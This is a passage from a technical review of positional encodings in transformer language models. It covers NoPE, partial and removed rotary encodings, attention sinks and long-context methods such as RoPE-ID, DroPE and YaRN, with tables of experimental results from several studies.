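Their theory follows how much each input token contributes to a later token's vector. In a network that consists only of attention, these contributions are the entries of the product of the layers' attention matrices. Take a text of three tokens and let every layer spread its attention evenly. The contributions to the third token's vector are then:

| Number of layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
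|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The first token's share of the information in later tokens grows with every layer. The third token, for example, receives information from the first both directly and through the second. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% exponentially fast in any such network with bounded weights, whatever the words are. The proof relies on softmax attention, which never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero.

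A positional penalty works against this bias. With an ALiBi penalty of $m$ per place, Wu and colleagues find that the largest contribution after $n+1$ layers comes from about $n/(e^m-1)$ places back. With $m = 0.5$, one of ALiBi's standard values, this is 17 places after 12 layers and 35 after 24. The whole network draws most heavily on tokens further back, even though each layer on its own gives the most weight to the nearest tokens.

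The theorem leaves out residual connections and feed-forward layers. Residual connections add each token's own vector back after every attention step, so in a real transformer the first token should come to dominate much more slowly, if at all.

Wu and colleagues also connect this finding to attention sinks, but the two differ. In the three-token example, no layer gives the first token more attention than the other tokens, yet the first token comes to dominate the result. By contrast, a typical sink receives a large attention weight but contributes very little because its value vector is short.

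Their experiments address the hypothesis more directly. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by its label, and ended with an item whose label the network had to find earlier in the sequence. In the training data, the matching item was either the first or the last of the eight, with equal probability. To measure position bias, they put the same item at two positions and counted only one of its labels as correct, then swapped which position had the correct label and compared accuracy.

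Two-layer networks with sinusoidal position vectors or RoPE learned to favour both ends of the sequence. The network with just the causal mask learned to favour only the start. Wu and colleagues reason that it should have learned to favour both ends if the mask could replace a positional encoding. The last label comes directly before the final item, so favouring it would have resembled what a previous-token head does.

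This is good evidence about small networks made of attention layers, but weaker evidence about full transformers. The networks had feed-forward layers only in the final classifier, so none could compute a position between the first and second attention layers for the second to use. Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof relies on such a computation. The sequences also had no BOS token to supply the $1/i$ signal.

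Haviv and colleagues' language model had feed-forward layers throughout and predicted text well without a positional encoding. The next word usually depends heavily on the last few words and their order, so a model that could only favour the start of the text would probably have done much worse. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that the attention patterns of trained NoPE models mostly resemble those of models with T5's relative encoding, which adds a learned number to each attention score based on the offset between the two tokens.

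Both findings suggest that trained NoPE models can favour nearby tokens, but nobody appears to have identified an individual previous-token head in one. The random-token test that Wang, Variengien and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small would be an easy way to look for one. First-layer heads should give the previous token no more than an equal share of attention. If heads in later layers score highly, plotting their attention by position would show whether it spreads to other tokens towards the end of the text. Removing these heads and measuring induction accuracy would show whether the model uses them for induction, as other models do.

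### Removing part of the rotation

Barbero and colleagues measured what a model loses without a positional encoding, and how much of the encoding it needs. Their method, $p$-RoPE, rotates only the fastest share $p$ of the coordinate pairs and leaves the rest alone:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m \le pd/2} q_i^{(m)\top} \rho\big((j-i)g_m\big)\, k_j^{(m)} + \sum_{m > pd/2} q_i^{(m)\top} k_j^{(m)}$$

With $p = 1$ this is ordinary RoPE, and with $p = 0$ it is NoPE. The second sum doesn't depend on position, so a head can use it to match words by content at any distance. Slow rotary pairs allow this only approximately. Previous-token heads can still use the fast pairs.

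In a head with 128 pairs, 0.75-RoPE stops the slowest 32 from rotating. Over a context of 8,192 tokens, they would otherwise rotate between about 50 degrees and 1.3 full turns. 0.25-RoPE keeps only the fastest 32 rotating, all of which complete a full turn within 59 tokens.

Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch on English Wikipedia and, separately, on FlanV2, a collection of instructions with answers. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and used sequences of 8,192 tokens. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text.

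| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| 0.25-RoPE | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| 0.75-RoPE | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE with base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| RoPE without its fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Leaving out the rotary encoding raised perplexity by 8.9% on Wikipedia and 3.1% on FlanV2. Rotating only the fastest quarter of the dimension pairs recovered 83% of the difference on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2. The rotary construction of a previous-token head relies most on these pairs, so the recovery fits the idea that a NoPE model performs worse because it lacks sharp positional heads in its early layers.

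The last row complicates this explanation. Without the fastest quarter of the pairs, the model did about as well as with ordinary RoPE, slightly better on Wikipedia and 0.4% worse on FlanV2. The fastest remaining pair rotates only 0.1 radians per token. If a head places the peak of that pair's cosine on the previous token, the tokens on either side score 0.5% less.

Like GPT-2's early heads, a head could instead use the steep part of the curve, where the score changes by about 10% of its maximum with each token. The model could also combine rotations with signals from the mask over several layers. Barbero and colleagues don't report these models' attention patterns, so it is unclear whether the models have previous-token heads.

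The advantage of 0.75-RoPE over ordinary RoPE is only 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2, and the results don't show how much perplexity varies between runs. They are better evidence that the slowest rotations are unnecessary at this length than that those rotations are harmful. Barbero and colleagues expect a larger benefit with longer contexts but lacked the resources to test this.

### Attention sinks under six encodings

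Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models that differed only in their positional encoding. Each model had ten layers with eight heads per layer and about 60 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, and was trained on 5 billion tokens. The researchers then counted the heads with a sink, using their 30% threshold and 64-token texts without BOS.

| Encoding | Heads with a sink | Loss |
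|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Sinusoidal position vectors | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned position vectors | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Relative encoding from T5 | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.18% | 3.73 |

Haviv and colleagues compared NoPE with learned position vectors, while Barbero and colleagues compared it with RoPE, which is harder to match. Here, NoPE's perplexity is about 2% higher than with learned vectors but about 8% higher than with RoPE. This difference helps explain why NoPE looked so much better in Haviv and colleagues' experiment than in Gemma 2B.

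The test texts began with an ordinary word instead of a BOS token, so the NoPE model must have detected the first position through the causal mask. Sinks were more common with absolute position vectors. This fits GPT-2, where the first position vector marks the first token from the input onwards. The T5 figure is hard to interpret because that model trained poorly.

The exact ranking may depend on the training settings. Gu and colleagues also varied weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the RoPE model, the share of heads with a sink was 15% without weight decay and 41% at five times the usual strength, a larger difference than they found between encodings.

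A NoPE model can form a sink much more easily than a previous-token head because a sink only requires the model to distinguish the first token from the rest. If attention averages independent vectors evenly, the first token's attention output is about 1.4 times as long as the second's, regardless of text length. A previous-token head requires the model to distinguish neighboring tokens, and at position 1,000 their output lengths differ by only 0.05%.

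## Trained models whose rotary encoding is removed or pushed past its training length

A trained RoPE model, unlike a NoPE model, has weights that were learned with rotations of a certain size. Texts longer than those in training produce rotations the model never encountered, and an experimenter can also switch off some or all of the rotations. The failures that appear immediately show what the trained weights rely on. Far fewer remain after further training, and only those show what the architecture itself needs.

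### Opposed clusters and a short key

In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure on long texts to the geometry of queries and keys. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, with checks on Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. Before rotation, the keys in a head point in much the same direction, and so do the queries. In Llama, a single direction accounts on average for more than 75% of their total squared size. The two clusters tend to lie on opposite sides of the origin, so the score between a typical query and a typical key is negative.

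The first token's key is unusually short, so its score with any query is near zero. When the other scores in the row are negative, zero is the highest, and the first token becomes the sink. If the sink scores 0 and 999 other tokens score −10, the sink gets 96% of the attention. If ten of the others rise to +3, its share falls to 0.5%.

Gemma 7B's apostrophe head has a similar arrangement in its slow pair 119, where ordinary tokens score below zero and BOS slightly above it.

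*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position, and the sink did not weaken substantially in any of five models. The short key may also explain this result, because rotation does not change a vector's length and a short key therefore still scores near zero. But the experiment did not change the other keys, and Wertheimer and colleagues attribute the trouble in long texts to the rotation of those keys.

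### What extra length does to the clusters

Rotation turns each key by an angle that depends on its position, so keys that started in one tight cluster gradually spread out. Wertheimer and colleagues calculate how far this can go. Suppose all keys are multiples of one vector of length one, and let $\alpha_m$ be the length of its part in rotary pair $m$. Before rotation, one direction holds all of the keys' squared size. As the text grows, the largest share that any one direction holds approaches

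$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_m \alpha_m^2$$

This is at most one half, and only 1/128 if a key with 128 coordinates is spread evenly over its pairs. The limit is far off, since the slowest pair in Llama 3 needs about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn. At 64,000 tokens, for example, the theorem therefore gives the direction of the change but not its size.

Training compensates for the spread as far as the training length. In all three models, the average cosine similarity between queries and keys falls further as the text grows and rises again only after the training length, which is 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for the other two. Jonasson's rotary offset features follow a similar curve. For pair 119 of Gemma's apostrophe head, the angle and frequency give these contributions to the score of an ordinary token:

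| Distance from the attending token | 0 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | −5.3 | −8.7 | −6.5 | −0.2 | +6.2 |

From about 13,000 tokens on, the pair raises the scores of ordinary tokens by more than the 1.6 that BOS starts with. The head has 127 other pairs, so this illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how the whole head will behave.

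Wertheimer and colleagues then measured the sink's share of attention in Llama 3 8B at different text lengths. With rotations, the share varied widely but showed no decline up to 8,000 tokens, then fell sharply and approached zero. Without rotations, it started lower but stayed roughly constant at all lengths. A query's highest score with any key rose with length only when the rotations were on.

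The larger number of tokens in a longer text doesn't by itself explain why the sink's share of attention falls. If it did, the share would also fall without rotations, but that curve is flat. The flat curve was probably computed from the queries and keys of a model that otherwise ran normally. If so, it doesn't show how Llama would behave with the rotations off in every layer.

The measurements also don't establish Wertheimer and colleagues' claim that losing the sink ruins the model's output. The same rotations disrupt the match between a query and a distant word it should find, which could ruin the output by itself. One could test the claim by giving the first token its usual share of attention at 16,000 tokens, changing nothing else, and checking whether the predictions recover. Qiu and colleagues' gated models offer another test, because they hardly use a sink. If losing the sink is the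 main problem, these models should fail much less on texts past their training length, even without adjusted frequencies.

Extra length should matter less to a previous-token head, because its target is always one token back. The main risk is the near-matches that Du and colleagues call ghosts.

### Rotating half the pairs quickly

Wertheimer and colleagues propose a remedy, RoPE-ID, that rotates only half of each head's coordinates. The unrotated half keeps the clusters apart at any length. The other half rotates quickly. Each pair of coordinates in it takes between 32 and 2,048 tokens to complete a turn, so every pair completes at least two turns within a training text of 4,096 tokens, and longer texts introduce no new angles.

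They trained models with one and three billion parameters from scratch on 21 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on RULER, the long-text benchmark that Qiu and colleagues also used.

| Encoding | 1B, 4,000 tokens | 1B, 16,000 tokens | 3B, 4,000 tokens | 3B, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RoPE | 39.72 | 0.03 | 46.19 | 0.01 |
| Standard RoPE on half the coordinates | 43.07 | 0.00 | 51.28 | 0.03 |
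| Fast rotations on all coordinates | 16.04 | 2.37 | 28.02 | 5.14 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.15 | 14.29 | 44.86 | 21.95 |
| RoPE-ID with sharper attention | 39.15 | 30.83 | 44.86 | 42.00 |
| Standard RoPE with YaRN | 40.24 | 30.25 | 43.90 | 40.14 |

Neither half of the remedy is enough alone. Models with only fast rotations do badly even at the training length, probably because their heads have no coordinates left for matching words that are far apart.

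The sharpening in the fifth row multiplies all attention scores by a factor that grows slowly with text length. It roughly doubles the results at 16,000 tokens, so part of the failure comes from the growing number of tokens competing for attention rather than from overlapping clusters. YaRN does nearly as well as the full remedy, but it needed the final length of each text. On LongBench, a set of more natural long-text tasks, RoPE-ID scored higher than YaRN in the smaller model and lower in the larger one at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

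The second row tests a different design from $p$-RoPE, so its unfavourable result may not carry over. That design seems to keep RoPE's full range of speeds, including the slow pairs that $p$-RoPE stops rotating. By Wertheimer and colleagues' reasoning, 0.25-RoPE should cope with longer texts as well, because it rotates only the fastest quarter of the pairs.

### Switching off some of the frequencies

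An experimenter can disable a rotary pair in a trained model in two ways. Leaving the pair unrotated removes its information about distance, but the pair can still match content. Setting its coordinates to zero removes the content matching too. Results from the two methods are easy to confuse, especially for slow pairs, which mostly carry content.

Cheng and colleagues used the first method on the fixed-offset heads they had found in three models. They divided the frequencies into fast, medium and slow thirds, left six pairs from one third unrotated, and recomputed how much attention each head gave to its preferred offset. Attention to that offset fell most when the fast pairs were unrotated, slightly for the medium pairs and least for the slow ones. This is direct evidence that the trained heads rely on the fast rotations. However, they pooled heads with offsets from zero to four, so there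 is no separate figure for previous-token heads.

The slow pairs matter most for copying. Bayram (2026, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*) hid a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase in a long book passage, then asked the model for the passphrase. Bayram identified retrieval heads, which attend to the hidden passphrase when the model is about to answer, and set 32 of each head's 128 coordinates to zero. Zeroing the slowest 32 cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random ones left it at 98%. The same change in other heads of the same layers had no effect, and the slow coordinates mattered in all five models tested.

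In OLMo-2 7B, one of the five models, the fastest of the zeroed pairs turns only about 12 degrees over 4,096 tokens. These coordinates are almost unrotated, so zeroing them mainly removes what the head uses to recognise the right words. The result therefore doesn't mean that copying needs slow rotation.

Bayram also cites a 2025 study by Chiang and Yogatama, in which masking the fast coordinates of retrieval heads did not have this effect. The masking left the previous-token heads intact. Disabling the fast pairs in every head could still make copying fail, because induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

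The two methods should affect the sink differently. In pair 119 of Gemma's apostrophe head, leaving the pair unrotated would preserve the difference of 6.9 between BOS and ordinary tokens, while zeroing the pair would erase it. Jonasson also proposes that slow pairs with large norms are one way heads keep selecting the sink at every distance. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* randomly rotates the first key, which changes fast and slow pairs together, so this experiment can't show which of them the sink uses.

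### Removing the encoding after training

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI and Oxford removed the rotations from all layers and then trained the model a little longer at its original text length. They call the method DroPE and the extra training recalibration.

The need for recalibration implies that removal does harm at first, and the construction of a rotary previous-token head predicts one part of it. With RoPE switched off, the score in the ideal head that attends $r$ places back becomes

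$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \big\|\psi^{(m)}\big\|^2 \cos(r g_m)$$

The right-hand side contains neither $i$ nor $j$, so all tokens get the same score. At the 1,000th token, a previous-token head that had been perfect would give its target only 0.1% of the attention. The attention sink is more likely to survive, because it relies on a short key among opposed clusters, which doesn't depend on rotation.

Gelberg and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how much of the harm is permanent. They trained a 494-million-parameter model on a fixed total of 16 billion tokens, removing its rotary encoding at different points and training on the remaining tokens without it.

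| When the rotations were removed | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 of 16,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

The model trained without rotations throughout ended 9.4% worse than the ordinary one. The model that lost them only for the last eighth of training ended almost level with the ordinary one, even though it then had the same architecture as the first. The 9.4% gap therefore reflects how the model learned, not a limit on what a NoPE transformer of this size can compute. Much of the gap that Barbero and colleagues measured between NoPE and RoPE on Wikipedia may have the same cause.

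Results were similar for models with larger training budgets. SmolLM-360M had trained on 600 billion tokens. After its rotary encoding was removed, it regained more than 95% of its performance on six multiple-choice benchmarks within 5 billion tokens of further training, and its average eventually reached 53.4%, compared with 53.1% before. SmolLM-1.7B's average rose from 60.25% to 60.62%. These small gains may come from the extra training rather than from removing the rotations. Short multiple-choice questions also hardly test whether a model can count positions.

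Recalibration training became unstable at the highest of three learning rates and ended at a loss of 6.33. Normalizing the queries and keys lowered this loss to 2.50. At the two lower rates, recalibration worked without normalization.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) repeats the procedure on a 120-billion-parameter model and reports that the loss recovered cleanly. That model combines sparse attention with recurrent layers, which process tokens in sequence and so provide their own information about token order. The result shows that the procedure works at a much larger scale, but it is weaker evidence about pure transformers.

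Recalibration can't restore every head, even where it restores perplexity. Barbero and colleagues proved that a NoPE head in the first layer can't be a previous-token head, whatever its weights and however the model acquired them. If Gemma 7B went through this procedure, its first-layer previous-token head could not return in that layer. A later layer would have to attend to the previous token using signals from the causal mask, or the model would have to manage without such a head. Measuring previous-token scores in each layer before removal, right after it and after recalibration would show which happens.

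### Why the encoding helps early in training

A model can do without rotations at the end of training and still profit from them at the start if they mainly help it to form positional heads. To examine this, Gelberg and colleagues define a head's positional bias as a weighted sum of its attention weights on a text of $T$ tokens:

$$A^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i} c_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij} = 0$$

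The score $A^c$ measures attention to the previous token when $c_{i,i-1}$ is 1 and the other weights in the row are $-1/(i-1)$. Uniform attention then scores zero, and a perfect previous-token head scores close to one. The gradient of $A^c$ with respect to the model's parameters limits how fast training can build such a head.

If all the tokens in a text are identical, every NoPE head attends evenly and this gradient is exactly zero, but it can be nonzero for a RoPE head. Real texts contain different words, but an untrained model's word embeddings are random vectors close to zero. Gelberg and colleagues prove that if the embeddings are similar enough, a NoPE model's attention stays nearly even in all layers and the gradient stays small, whatever the length of the text.

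The theorem may be of little use for real models at the start of training. It assumes that normalization enlarges differences between tokens by at most a fixed factor. But normalization scales small vectors up, so two embeddings near zero can end up far apart, which loosens the bound.

Their measurements don't depend on this assumption. In newly initialized models, the gradients towards attending to the current token and to the previous token were larger with RoPE in every layer, and the difference grew with depth. This is good evidence that rotations give positional heads an early advantage. But it covers only initialization, and doesn't show that the slow formation of previous-token heads accounts for the whole difference in perplexity.

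By the time the rotary encoding is removed, training has made the model's token vectors differ from one another and its attention uneven, and its later layers can already use information about the previous word. Recalibration therefore only has to establish a new source for that information, rather than the whole circuit.

### Long texts without rotations

DroPE is meant to let models process texts longer than those they were trained on. Gelberg and colleagues argue that methods such as YaRN can't fully do this, because these methods have to slow down the slowest pairs to keep their angles within the range seen in training. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, doubling the context with YaRN hardly changed the average attention pattern of a positional head, which uses fast pairs, but it moved attention to different tokens in a head that attends by content.

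They compare YaRN with simply cutting a text down to the training length. If a hidden fact is equally likely to be anywhere, cutting a text of twice that length should leave half of the facts findable. The results for SmolLM-360M come remarkably close to this:

| Text length, relative to training | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from cutting the text | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
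| Found with YaRN | 48.25% | 25.62% | 12.18% |
| Found with DroPE | 74.92% | 55.00% | 52.20% |

YaRN doesn't always behave like this. With YaRN, the one-billion-parameter model of Wertheimer and colleagues kept three quarters of its RULER score at four times the training length.

DroPE's advantage is also smaller on ordinary tasks than on finding hidden facts. On all of LongBench, SmolLM-360M scored 13.81 with DroPE and 13.07 with YaRN. On three selected tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.08 with DroPE after 20 billion tokens of recalibration, 19.14 with YaRN and 20.03 unchanged.

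Removing the rotations doesn't remove every problem of length. As in RoPE-ID, Gelberg and colleagues sharpen the attention scores for longer texts, by a factor they tune on separate texts of the target length. For the 494-million-parameter model it is

$$\beta = 1 + 0.412 \ln s$$

where $s$ is the text length divided by the training length, so scores grow by 29% when the length doubles. SmolLM-360M needs only 7%. No angle is unfamiliar in these models, but a head still has to pick out one token from twice as many.
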